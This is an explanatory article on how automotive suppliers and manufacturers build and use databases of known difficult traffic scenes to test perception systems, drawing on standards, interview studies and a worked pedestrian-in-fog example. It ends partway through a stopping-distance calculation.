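# Expert-Curated Databases of Difficult Scenes for Testing Automotive Perception

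## What a database of known difficult scenes is for

A known-case database is a collection of difficult traffic scenes that experts have chosen and a company uses to test successive products. One entry might show a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk in fog. An earlier product failed to detect that person in time, so engineers run every new product on the same scene to see whether it also fails.

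The companies are mostly suppliers, which sell sensors, perception software or driver-assistance systems to vehicle manufacturers. They release each sensor and its software in successive versions, called product generations, and fog is as much a problem for a new generation as for the one it replaces. No supplier's database appears to be open to outside inspection. Outsiders learn about these databases from company statements and from inferences based on published methods, and the inferences deserve less trust.

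### What a perception system gets wrong

A perception system is the combination of sensors and software that lists the objects around a vehicle and their positions. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light) deliver raw data, and algorithms, most of them machine-learned, fuse the data into a list of road users and other movable objects. Separate software, the planner, uses that list to decide whether to brake or steer.

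The list can miss a real object (a false negative) or include one that does not exist (a false positive, or ghost). It can also give an object the wrong class, such as reporting a pedestrian as a cyclist, or the wrong position or speed. In practice these errors overlap. To score a list, evaluators match each reported object to a real one, often only if the two are within a set distance, for example 2 metres. Under that rule, a pedestrian reported 2.5 metres from her true position counts as two errors, a missed person and a ghost.

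Equal errors are also not equally dangerous. Missing a pedestrian straight ahead matters more than missing one far off to the side, and mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist does harm only if the planner treats cyclists less cautiously. Hoss and colleagues point out that most of the common scores don't account for this, because they measure average similarity to a reference list.

How testing is divided between supplier and manufacturer depends on which parts each one builds. A supplier may deliver a sensor with its recognition software sealed inside, because the algorithm is its intellectual property, and engineers elsewhere then see only the object list. The vehicle manufacturer connects that list to a planner and brakes, and is responsible for the result. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, for instance, the manufacturer must demonstrate compliance to a technical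 service. The supplier may have to develop its part before anyone has decided what the rest of the car will do. ISO 26262, the international standard on electrical and electronic faults, covers this situation under the name "safety element out of context". A supplier can therefore test whether a pedestrian appears in the list, and at what range. Whether the car then stops in time also depends on its speed, planner and brakes, so testing that requires the whole function. This division changes when a supplier sells the whole braking function.

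### Edge cases and corner cases

Engineers tend to call the scenes in such a database edge cases or corner cases, but they do not agree on what these terms mean.

Later authors most often start from the definition in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), a set of excerpts from a conference paper by the safety researcher Philip Koopman with Kane and Black. The paper defines an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention before a vehicle can deal with it safely. Though rare, the situation must come up often enough across a full-scale fleet to be a problem. A corner case is a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It becomes an edge case only if the combination is infrequent and produces some new effect in the system. An edge case need not look unusual to a human, as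 in the paper's example of a light haze that makes perception fail.

Vater and colleagues revised this definition in 2023, as Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) report in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. Vater's group added novelty as a criterion, so electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared, even where they were not rare. They also proposed that an edge case is a boundary case of one parameter, such as exceptionally low visibility, whereas a corner case combines several parameters that are each normal. Rahmani and colleagues adopt the revised definition without the boundary clause, and they survey work on edge and corner cases together because so many authors use the terms interchangeably.

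Other sources define these terms differently. DIN SAE SPEC 91381, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), allows an edge case to involve "one or more" extreme parameters. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, restricts the term to a single value that is rare but plausible. It defines a corner case as a combination of values that are each rare, whereas Koopman's definition combines values that are each ordinary. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) uses "corner case" for any data that are infrequent or show a critical situation, including dead pixels in a camera. Koopman has since changed his definition, and his *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) counts as an edge case anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is on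 the road.

The pedestrian in fog is an edge case if the fog alone is extreme. It is a corner case if moderate fog, an unexpected crossing place and dark clothing cause trouble only in combination. It may be neither for a product that handles the scene without special effort. The broad definitions are the most workable. An edge case is a rare or novel situation that occurs often enough across a whole fleet to need specific design attention, and a corner case is a rare combination of conditions that are each normal. Koopman, Kane and Black note in their 2019 text that once engineers have identified and handled an edge case, it is by definition no longer one. By that standard, a known-case database largely holds former edge cases, which is a good reason to call its contents "known cases" and avoid the dispute over terms.

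They also observe that the cases left over after normal design work depend on the test plan, chance, and the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that a system is designed for. Two competent suppliers should therefore end up with different databases.

### How a scene becomes a hazard

The pedestrian in fog can come to harm even when nothing in the car is broken. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and the remaining hazards fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF. It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies.

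A functional insufficiency is a limitation in a system's design or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour. It may lie in the specification, which might, for example, omit an uncommon road sign that the system must handle. It may also lie in the system's technical capability. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example. An insufficiency can remain in a product for years without consequence until a triggering condition, meaning a condition in a scene, exposes it and starts a hazardous reaction.

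In the fog scene, the chain begins when fog lowers the contrast between a pedestrian in the road and the background (triggering condition). The recognition software cannot detect a person at that contrast (functional insufficiency). The pedestrian is therefore missing from the object list, so the planner does not brake and the car drives on at speed (hazardous behaviour). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper that models such chains for machine-learned components, adds that when the error is a missed object, the triggering condition includes the object itself as well as whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. A database entry that records only "fog" is therefore incomplete, because fog over an empty road cannot cause the software to miss a pedestrian.

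*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that ISO's definitions are circular. The standard defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by reference to hazardous behaviour, but its figures explain hazardous behaviour by reference to functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. In practice, a scene in a database is a triggering condition only for a system that reacts badly to it. Until that reaction is proven, the scene is what ISO calls a "potential triggering condition", as quoted in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023). The fog scene is an established triggering condition for the product that failed and a potential one for its successor.

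### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. The system handles the scenarios in two of these areas safely. Developers work on the other two, which ISO's 2021 draft of the standard numbers Area 2 (known and hazardous) and Area 3 (unknown and hazardous).

A known-case database addresses Area 2. Each entry is a known scene that has proved hazardous or that experts have reason to think is hazardous. If engineers change the product so that it handles the scene, the scene becomes known and not hazardous for that product generation. The next generation has new software and possibly new sensors, so the scene may be hazardous again. If the new version fails a case that the earlier one handled, engineers call that a regression, and catching regressions is the most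 obvious use of the database.

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistics-based testing that the risk from unknown ones (Area 3) is low enough. A list of past failures cannot meet the second requirement. Koopman, Kane and Black make two arguments that apply here, although they are discussing simulation and road testing, not suppliers' databases. A system debugged until it passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the faults that those tests can find, and it may still fail on a scene that differs very slightly (software testers call this the pesticide paradox). And if rare failures have an almost endless number of different causes, removing even a large number of those causes one by one may barely change the total risk.

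The database also lacks any measure of exposure, which is how often a condition or scene occurs in real driving. Experts can know that a scene is possible and dangerous without knowing whether a fleet encounters it daily or once a decade. They also cannot calculate how often pedestrians cross in fog by multiplying the frequency of fog by the frequency of crossing pedestrians, because the two may be related. For example, fog often forms in the early morning, when some people are walking to work but most are not out. ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this kind of statistical dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions.

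### From a sentence to a test

An expert's knowledge usually begins as a sentence, and a computer needs numbers. Engineers bridge the gap with three levels of description. Hoss and colleagues illustrate them with rain:

- Functional scenario, in words: it rains.
- Logical scenario, with parameters and their ranges: uniform rain, measured in millimetres per hour.
- Concrete scenario, with one value for each parameter: 2 millimetres per hour.

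A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, and engineers can test only some of them. A slight change in the weather can sometimes make a neural network produce a very different output, so it is unsafe to assume that a system which passes at 2 and at 4 millimetres of rain per hour will also pass at 3.

There are two broad ways to obtain the scenes. Knowledge-driven testing uses scenes that people derive from expert analysis, experience, rules or past failures. Examples include known-case databases and systematic studies of how each function of a camera or lidar could deviate from its intended behaviour. This work mostly yields functional scenarios, so someone still has to choose parameters and values. Data-driven testing samples or mines scenes from large amounts of recorded driving. These scenes are already nearly concrete, but engineers must recognise a stretch of recording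 as an instance of a logical scenario before they can vary it. Unlike expert lists, randomly collected driving data also yields estimates of exposure. In 2021 Hoss and colleagues knew of no scientific publication that generated scenarios from data specifically for testing perception in a safety context.

They regard the two approaches as complementary, and the committee behind the first version of the SOTIF standard seems to have agreed. Annex D of ISO/PAS 21448, published in 2019, named both expert-constructed scenarios and large-scale random recording as ways to check perception. The 2022 edition replaced that document, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and reworked the annexes, so that wording belongs to 2019. The newer text still has a clear counterpart to the idea. It has one clause on evaluating known scenarios and another on unknown ones, and its examples of suitable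 measures include both deliberately injecting potential triggering conditions and long-term vehicle testing. ISO began studying a working draft of the next revision on 3 July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains in force until that revision is finished.

### Replaying a recorded scene

The cheapest way to test a new product on an old scene is a replay test, in which engineers run the new perception software on recorded sensor data. The recording has to contain the raw signals, because an object list from the old software would preserve that software's mistakes. The engineers match the new software's object list against a reference list, count the missed objects, ghosts and other errors, and compare the result with a pass criterion and the previous version's result.

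A replay uses data from the original sensor in its original mounting position, so it tests only the software. The car's recorded motion also stays the same whatever the new software reports, so a replay cannot show how earlier braking would have changed the scene. According to Hoss and colleagues, the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*, by a group of manufacturers, suppliers and startups, nevertheless recommends reprocessing field recordings on validated replay equipment whenever the algorithms change.

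Testing a perception system requires reference data to compare its output with. Engineers distinguish a reference from ground truth, the perfect description that nobody has; a reference only needs to be closer to the truth than the system under test. The most common method is to have people label the recording, usually with help from software that can move backwards and forwards through it. This needs no extra equipment, but if fog hides a pedestrian in the camera's images, the person labelling them may leave her out too, and perception software that missed her would then pass. A satellite positioning receiver carried by the pedestrian avoids this problem and can be accurate to a few centimetres. But it works only when she is a participant in a staged test, and a receiver worn as a backpack changes how she appears to the sensors. Objects block a drone's view less, but its cameras also have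 to film through the fog.

Developers who repeatedly evaluate their software on one test set can unintentionally tune it to that set. A database of known difficult scenes is especially vulnerable to this because it is meant to be reused. A supplier that wants an unbiased result has to withhold some recordings of each scene from the people who train the software.

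## How perception companies and BMW collect known cases

Most of what outsiders know about how companies collect difficult scenes comes from engineers who spoke to researchers anonymously. Between December 2021 and April 2022, a Swedish team held seven group interviews with 19 people who work on perception systems (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, 2023). The participants included product owners, test engineers, data scientists and a safety engineer. They came from three international vehicle manufacturers, one supplier and one firm that labels recordings for others, according to a companion paper, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023).

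Only one of the five companies is a supplier, so the interviews are better evidence about manufacturers than about suppliers. The researchers promised confidentiality and did not publish full transcripts or specific details of how any company works.

### Scenes in place of requirements

Scenarios or edge cases came up in six of the seven interviews, and 11 of the 19 people discussed them. One reason is that engineers struggle to write down in advance everything a perception system has to do. Conventional development starts with a list of requirements and breaks each one down into requirements on smaller parts. One interviewee thought it impossible to specify an autonomous vehicle's behaviour that way. They described starting instead with a rough set of requirements, running the software on scenes from simulation or the road, and learning from the results how the system should behave. One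 team was trying to derive its high-level requirements from a database of scenarios.

A scene in such a database, such as a recording of a pedestrian in fog, tests the software and also helps define what "detects pedestrians in fog" means, because nobody has written a complete definition. The weak point of these databases is coverage. One interviewee wondered how to tell whether a dataset contains enough children, and enough variety of children. Engineers could group the children by their size in the image or by their surroundings, but the interviewee did not settle which grouping would give a usable measure.

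*Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer account of the interviews by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, gives more detail on testing. One participant described replaying recorded drives and running a structured scenario database once a first version of the software works. Another described running millions of scenarios and judging the system by statistics on safety, performance and comfort. Such statistics are a sensible way to judge a system on a large sample, but they suit a known-case database badly because one newly missed pedestrian among a million scenarios would not visibly change an average. Somebody therefore has to check the known cases one by one.

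### Rare scenes and unreliable labels

Engineers can't record more examples of a rare scene on demand. One interviewee said that to get more images of animals, somebody has to search existing recordings for the few frames that contain one, then send those frames for labelling. Dangerous scenes are even harder to collect because nobody can safely record enough of them, and without enough real examples it is difficult to build a realistic simulation.

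One participant did not trust synthetic camera or lidar data for validation at all, and argued that proving such data useful would probably take more real data than validating without it. Teams therefore often reuse the rare recordings they have. Habibullah and colleagues warn that reusing data from one scenario in another can make a test less realistic and its scores less accurate.

The recordings also need labels, and the interviewees worried more about whether these were consistent than whether they were precise. They were less bothered by a box drawn two pixels too wide than by an object labeled as one class in one image and a different class in the next. One engineer blamed the inconsistency on how "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". At a workshop in April 2022, Heyn and colleagues asked people from industry to vote on which annotation problems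 mattered most. Only 31 votes were cast. Consistency came first with about five (16 percent), one more than the runners-up, and pixel precision got none.

Rare scenes make the problem worse because the instructions seldom cover them. When a car is halfway through a lane change, annotators disagree about which lane it is in. An interviewee asked whether an annotator who is unsure should guess or mark the object as unclear. Time limits also make the problem worse, and Heyn and colleagues give 20 seconds per image as an example. One engineer's team picked out scenes where it expected bad labels, such as rainy nights, when annotators may label people less accurately than by day.

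If one annotator marks the pedestrian in fog and another, working on a later version of the labels, calls her unclear, the software's score changes even though the software is the same. Engineers could then mistake the label change for a regression, or miss a real regression. A company that keeps a scene for years also has to keep the labelling instructions and record which version the annotators used.

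### What manufacturers and suppliers tell each other

A supplier's database depends partly on what its customers report, and interviews by Heyn and colleagues suggest that this exchange works poorly. Traditionally, the manufacturer writes a specification and the supplier delivers a product that meets it. The manufacturer sees the details of development only at joint reviews, often on the supplier's premises. Several participants said this arrangement no longer works for machine-learned software. One described choosing suppliers partly for their willingness to make changes without renegotiating the contract each time.

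Specifications are a large part of the difficulty. One interviewee complained that customers ask for things like never missing a pedestrian, which engineers must turn into feasible requirements for each component. For data, the same company wrote text documents stating how much to collect and in what distribution. Manufacturers pressed for better-defined quality measures, but an interviewee who faced these demands admitted that suppliers found it very hard to come up with them. Those on the annotation side similarly complained that some clients set precise accuracy targets but sent recordings that made the targets basically impossible to meet.

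One practice comes close to an exchange of known weaknesses. An interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that when a manufacturer first meets a supplier, it expects the supplier to present the assumptions behind its product and the "safety holes" that remain under those assumptions. The manufacturer then analyses the hazards of the complete vehicle and sets safety requirements that the supplier must meet to win the project. Later they review the supplier's safety argument together, because the manufacturer has to build it into its own.

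So a customer may well learn about a product's known failures. The interviewee didn't say whether the supplier also shares the scenes that revealed them. A manufacturer has reason to ask for those scenes, since one participant wanted to be able to prove due diligence in case of litigation and didn't think a supplier's word that the product will work was enough.

### A catalogue for every release

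A second Swedish study comes closer to describing a known-case database. For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people from seven companies between May and November 2022. LinkedIn lists four of the companies under vehicle manufacturing and three under IT services. Both studies recruited from the small Swedish industry and may include some of the same companies, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be from separate samples.

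Two engineers at a large vehicle manufacturer told Song and colleagues that a company needs to define and evolve a scenario catalogue or database on which it tests every software release. They described this as a need, so it is unclear how far their own company had got. A colleague at the same manufacturer, whose team is responsible for sensor performance, said that a major part of the team's testing for every software change is to recreate scenes from collected driving data in simulation and run the new version on them.

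This team collects scenes in two ways. In hazard analyses, experts try to list every known insufficiency of a function, the conditions that trigger it and the criteria for accepting it. The team also searches recordings. For automatic emergency braking, it has a representative set covering hundreds of thousands of kilometres. Engineers define a hazardous event, such as full braking for no reason, and search the set for everything that triggers it. The triggers become test cases for later versions.

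This second route is data-driven, but its results would fit in a known-case database. It works better for failures that are obvious in the recording, such as a car braking hard for no reason. When a pedestrian is missing from the object list, the error can be found only if something else, such as a label or another sensor, shows that she was there.

Another large manufacturer has an accident research team that analyses every accident involving a customer's vehicle, selects the critical scenarios and publishes an annual report for use in testing. This is the clearest account in either study of how a company uses failures in customers' vehicles in testing, but the process would miss failures that a driver corrected in time because it starts with crashes.

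Song and colleagues report that these companies still select test scenarios mostly by hand. At one company, test teams analyse the system, design the strategy and pick the scenes. Another had begun to involve developers, who know the design better. In *Test Case Specification Techniques and System Testing Tools in the Automotive Industry*, Zyberaj, Hirmer and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that automotive testing in general often depends on individual expertise rather than a systematic strategy. Two of them work at Mercedes-Benz, and their review covers far more than perception.

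One interviewee said that an expert list gives a good foundation at the start "but soon hits the ceiling on the coverage". Others pointed out that experts' time is limited and that each expert judges risk from personal experience. The sensor team said it tested its detection range on the worst case and assumed that anything easier would be safe. The two colleagues who wanted a release catalogue rejected that assumption, especially for perception software based on deep learning. They wanted the catalogue to include common scenes as well as extreme ones.

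An interviewee at a third manufacturer thought the right mix depends on liability. A supplier of driving functions has limited responsibility and may concentrate on problematic scenes, whereas the vehicle's maker must ensure that the whole vehicle copes with every scenario in its operating conditions. If that is right, a narrow database of known cases suits a supplier better than the vehicle makers it sells to.

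### BMW's selection procedure

BMW has publicly described how it proposes to choose edge cases for automated driving. Benoit Vanholme, a verification and validation expert at the company, presented the procedure on 11 May 2021 at an online workshop held by ARCADE, an EU-funded project on road automation. *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases* (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021) summarises his talk but doesn't show how far BMW had put the procedure into practice.

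The procedure starts with scenarios that matter for safety. Vanholme's example was a car approaching a stationary object in its lane. Engineers then choose factors in the vehicle and its surroundings that make the scenario hard for the system, considering sensing, planning and acting separately. The proceedings do not list his factors, but for the stationary object they might include a dark surface, a low sun, a dirty camera lens and a wet road. A low sun and a dirty lens mainly impair the camera, while a wet road mainly lengthens the braking distance.

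Next, the engineers combine the factors. Four factors that are each present or absent give 16 versions of the scenario, and a realistic list has many more factors and values. BMW therefore selects combinations by exposure, severity (how badly people could be hurt) and controllability (whether the hazard can still be averted once it arises).

ISO 26262 uses the same three criteria to rate hazards from faults, but its controllability criterion depends on the driver or other people at risk. In the proceedings, controllability seems to refer to control by the automated system, which makes sense for a car whose driver may not be watching the road.

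Engineers test the selected cases to find those that expose a defect. They work out which parameters cause the defect and how far it extends, then rate its severity. The proceedings do not say who makes the final decision on whether to accept the defect, which takes exposure into account. When a participant asked about related factors, such as rain and dirt, Vanholme replied that the statistics allow for the correlation. He added that if BMW cannot solve an edge case, it can restrict the conditions in which the system operates.

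Exposure estimates are thus used both to choose the cases and to judge the defects. A wrong estimate could keep a dangerous combination out of the tests or make a defect found in testing seem acceptable. Even if BMW restricted the operating conditions to exclude dense fog, for example, the car would still have to recognise the fog, a perception task that itself deserves an entry in the database.

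Vanholme named expert knowledge and real-world driving data as the main sources of edge cases. He treated customer data and accident databases only as inspiration, because they reflect human driving in cars at levels 0 to 2 of the usual automation scale, where a person drives or must constantly supervise. He meant this ranking to hold until data became available from cars at level 3 and above, which drive themselves in at least some conditions.

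One interviewee in Song and colleagues' study gave the same argument in more detail. Many human accidents come from drink, distraction or speeding, which an automated car should avoid. Human drivers also anticipate and avoid many dangers that would be hard for a machine, and these avoided accidents go unreported. But two other interviewees, both at manufacturers, called accident reports and ordinary driving data fundamental for finding unknown cases.

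The argument is stronger for a whole automated car than for a perception system. If a camera and its software miss a dark object while a person is driving, they will probably also miss it when the car drives itself. So a supplier has more reason than BMW to treat customers' data as a main source, provided that the cars record enough to show what the camera missed.

Vanholme said BMW did not yet know whether results on edge cases transfer to easier ones, or whether designing edge cases is an efficient way to find defects. Designing them is efficient only if specific factors cause the defects. If defects occur more or less at random, a carefully built case is no more likely to reveal one than an ordinary drive.

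### What suppliers and developers publish

Mobileye, which supplies camera-based driver assistance to many manufacturers, announced in 2022 that engineers could search its roughly 200 petabytes of driving data in ordinary language and get thousands of results within seconds, even for rare conditions. *Diagnosing the long tail* (Mobileye, 2026) describes two newer tools, Meteor and Genario, that extend this work from search to diagnosis.

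Meteor searches recordings for failures and proposes an explanation. In the published example, the software gave too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road or appear at long range. Meteor then looks for similar scenes to test the explanation and, if they confirm it, collects more examples for training. Genario creates synthetic versions of the failure, varying the lighting, weather, road layout and position of the obstacle. Mobileye leaves out what it calls "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they are very unlikely to recur, and concentrates on failures it can reproduce.

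That last choice is a reasonable rule for admitting cases to a known-case database too, since a failure that nobody can reproduce makes a poor test. But the two tools supply training data, which a supplier has to keep separate from its test scenes. Mobileye reports no figures on how many failures the tools found or how much the software improved. It does not explain how a complaint from a customer's project enters the process, who approves a case, or whether each new product is tested against a fixed set of old failures. One company's description also doesn't show how Bosch, Aumovio (formerly part of Continental), ZF, Valeo, Magna or Denso work.

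Motional, which develops driverless vehicles and is not a supplier in the sense used here, gives more detail on what it stores with a scene. Its engineers compare what the car detected while driving with the output of a more powerful perception system that runs offline. They store the differences as attributes of the scene, such as an error in distance or heading, and label the objects that the car missed. A simple database query then retrieves all the scenes with a given kind of error. The method finds missed objects without needing a crash to reveal them, but only if the offline system detects them, which thick fog may prevent.

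Together, these accounts show that companies collect failures, label them, search for similar ones and rerun scenes after software changes. None of them includes a complete entry, the size of a collection, a pass threshold or a named role that admits and retires cases, all of which an outsider would want when checking a database. Judging from what the tests require, an entry would plausibly record the product generation that failed, the sensor's position, the weather, the reference labels and the reason for keeping the scene, but no supplier confirms this in these sources.

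### Sharing scenes and hiding weaknesses

Participants at the ARCADE workshop agreed that a shared library of edge cases would benefit everyone, and Kalisvaart and colleagues recommended a public one. AustriaTech, the Austrian contact point for automated driving, proposed testing vehicles against a standard catalogue in simulation and on proving grounds before testing them on public roads, with independent auditors in charge. It did not intend to compile the catalogue itself. Other speakers thought that a manufacturer might reduce its liability by validating a function against a common set, once someone had decided how often to test and what should follow a failure.

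The same workshop wanted each vehicle model's sensitivity to these cases to stay confidential, assuming that the normal mechanism for correcting critical safety problems remains in place. This compromise withholds a good deal from the public, who would see the scenes but not learn which products failed on them.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their difficult scenes private. According to *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study on why developers of autonomous vehicles rarely share crash and near-crash records, such datasets are expensive to produce and contain knowledge that is key to making the vehicles safer. Interviewees regarded that knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage. Sharing was politically difficult even inside a company. A database of difficult scenes is valuable for the same reasons, and it also lists the owner's past mistakes. However, some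 workshop participants argued that companies should not compete on safety.

Companies also face a technical obstacle, because a scene that is difficult for a lidar may be easy for a radar, and they combine these sensors differently. An interviewee told Song and colleagues that each organisation therefore has its own definition of a critical scenario, and that one company's scenarios may not apply to another's system, even if both systems have the same function. Participants at the ARCADE workshop said that retraining alone changes which scenes are difficult for the perception software, so they doubted that any closed set would stay useful for long.

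Several shared or shareable libraries already existed in May 2021. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick presented Safety Pool as a repository for developers, governments and researchers. It drew on accident databases, insurance claims and a systematic method for identifying how a control system can become unsafe. The Dutch research organisation TNO had a scenario database called StreetWise, and the French institute SystemX presented MOSAR, a library that combines driving datasets and accident records in common formats. The proceedings give no count of suppliers that contributed their own failures to any of these libraries, and describe them only as of 2021.

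Vanholme asked the workshop what kind of knowledge companies could share: methods, abstract descriptions or concrete cases. An abstract description is the easiest to share, because "pedestrian outside a crosswalk in fog" reveals little about any product. It is also the least useful for testing, because the supplier that receives it still has to turn it into a concrete scenario and find or stage the scene.

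## A pedestrian crossing in fog, worked from report to test

The following database entry is hypothetical, but it draws on published methods and crash data. It begins with a report from a manufacturer's test driver. Early on a November morning, in thick fog on a town road with a 50 km/h limit, a woman in a dark coat stepped off the right-hand kerb far from any crosswalk. The car, which had a camera and a radar, neither warned the driver nor braked. The driver braked and stopped just short of her.

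Both crossing pedestrians and fog have featured in real crashes. An automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in fog and other low-visibility conditions.

### Filing the report

Engineers first have to file the report under a condition they can search for and vary. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a hierarchy for this, based on the lists in ISO 21448 and a British standard. It divides environmental conditions into weather and illumination, weather into rain, snow, fog and other conditions, and these by intensity into light, medium and heavy. The report therefore belongs under environment, weather, fog, heavy, where heavy means visibility below 200 metres.

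The group applied its list to the emergency braking function of a small robot vehicle with four lidars as it drove towards a stationary object. They added one condition at a time so that they could tell what had caused a failure. For heavy fog, they listed the hazard that the lidars may register fog droplets as an object and make the robot brake unnecessarily, which is the reverse of the hazard in the field report. They rated this at the second-lowest level for both severity and exposure. A missed pedestrian at 50 km/h would deserve the top severity rating.

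The same fog can make the software miss a pedestrian or detect an object that isn't there, so the entry needs two recordings, one with the pedestrian and one of the same foggy road without her. If the supplier kept only the first, engineers could pass the test by making the software report objects on weaker evidence, and the car would then brake when nothing was there.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues also separate sensing from the algorithms that interpret the data. In this case, if the woman is faintly visible in the raw camera image but missing from the object list, better software might find her. If the image contains no trace of her, only a different sensor will help.

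The label "heavy fog" still has to be turned into a number. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* describes one way to do this, in which engineers link each condition to a measurable parameter, a type of limit and a value. Heavy fog would become a maximum visibility of 200 metres. When two conditions limit the same parameter, the stricter limit applies. In the paper's example, heavy snow allows 1 to 2,000 lux of light, but night means less than 1 lux, so a test of heavy snow at night uses the night value. The same rule would apply to fog at night.

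### Ranges and one concrete case

A visibility limit of 200 metres covers everything from a mild nuisance to near-blindness, so visibility needs a range, as do the other parameters. Crash data can help set several of these ranges. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues studied crashes between cars and pedestrians who crossed paths while both were travelling straight, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. Of 1,017 such crashes in a German database, 62 percent happened away from a designated crossing, 58 percent involved a pedestrian coming from the right, and 76 percent were on roads with limits of 40 to 50 km/h. In a Swedish insurance database, only 34 percent happened away from a designated crossing, so the importance of the crossing position may depend on the country.

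The study also examined reconstructions of 471 German crashes. In those where the pedestrian came from the right, the cars averaged 37 km/h (standard deviation 14) two seconds before impact, and the pedestrians averaged 7 km/h (standard deviation 4.4). The study did not evaluate weather, so its data can't help set the visibility range.

| Parameter | Range to vary | Concrete case |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 30–200 m | 50 m |
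| Car speed | 20–60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Crossing position | At a crosswalk or away from one, from either side | Away from any crosswalk, from the right |
| Walking speed | 3–11 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Clothing | High-visibility to dark | Dark coat, 30% contrast with the background |
| Light | 1–2,000 lux | 400 lux, low-beam headlights on |
| Road friction coefficient | 0.5–0.9 | 0.6 (damp asphalt) |

The speed in the concrete case is 50 km/h, the legal limit in Germany when fog cuts visibility below 50 metres. The values for clothing, light and friction are plausible choices, not measurements. A supplier with the original recording could replace some of them with better ones.

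### What fog does to each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between the pedestrian and the camera. They also scatter daylight into that path, which covers her and her surroundings with the same grey veil. In uniform fog by day, her contrast with the background falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ × exp(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast at close range, d is the distance in metres, and β measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a black object's contrast against the sky falls to 5 percent. Since exp(−3) is about 5 percent, visibility is roughly 3/β. A visibility of 50 metres gives a β of about 0.06 per metre, so at 30 metres the remaining contrast is exp(−1.8), or about 17 percent of the original. With 190 metres of visibility, which still counts as heavy fog, about 62 percent would remain at 30 metres.

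Although the visibility is 50 metres, this pedestrian's contrast falls to the 5 percent threshold at ln(0.30/0.05)/0.06, or about 30 metres. Visibility is defined using a black object against the sky, which starts with full contrast, while her coat starts with only 30 percent. The threshold describes human eyesight, and a particular detector may need more or less contrast.

Engineers can use the same formula to estimate the visibility that the driver did not measure. If the recording shows two similar lamp posts at 20 and 40 metres, with contrasts of 30 and 9 percent, then β is ln(30/9)/20, or 0.06 again. The estimate is rough because fog is seldom uniform along a street. The formula is also less reliable at night, when the car's headlights light up the droplets in front of the camera.

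Fog weakens a lidar's signal more because the light has to travel to the pedestrian and back. At 30 metres, the returning signal is exp(−3.6), or about 3 percent, of its clear-air value. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect light back, which caused the false objects in the robot study.

Fog affects radar much less. A typical automotive radar operates at about 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. That is hundreds of times the diameter of a fog droplet, so the droplets hardly disturb the waves. The radar would lose only a few percent of its signal over a 60-metre round trip in this fog.

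The pedestrian is hard for radar to detect because she reflects far less than a car does. The strength of an echo also falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of it. Radar normally picks out moving objects by how fast they approach or recede. A person walking across the road barely does either relative to the street around her, so her echo resembles that of a post or a parked car, apart from small variations from her swinging arms and legs. At 30 metres, a radar that can only separate objects 3 degrees apart also merges her with anything within about 1.6 metres of her.

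Streets contain many objects whose radar echoes can merge with the pedestrian's. Petersson and colleagues examined 33 crashes for which Volvo cars had stored camera images, and in 30 of them several posts stood on the side the pedestrian came from. Adding a radar is a sensible response to the field report, but it does not guarantee that the car will detect her, and the car in the report already had one.

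### Stopping distance and the pass criterion

The required detection range follows from the distance the car needs to stop. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues adapt a formula from a published safety model for automated driving:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed, ρ the response time (1 second), a the greatest possible acceleration during that time (2 m/s²), and b the braking deceleration (5 m/s², which damp asphalt can support). At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car covers 14.9 metres before it brakes and 25.2 metres while braking, about 40 metres in total. At 30 km/h it needs 20 metres. These figures are cautious because they assume the car accelerates during the response time. If it holds its speed instead, it needs 33 and 15 metres. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the distance at 50 km/h falls from 40 to about 29 metres.

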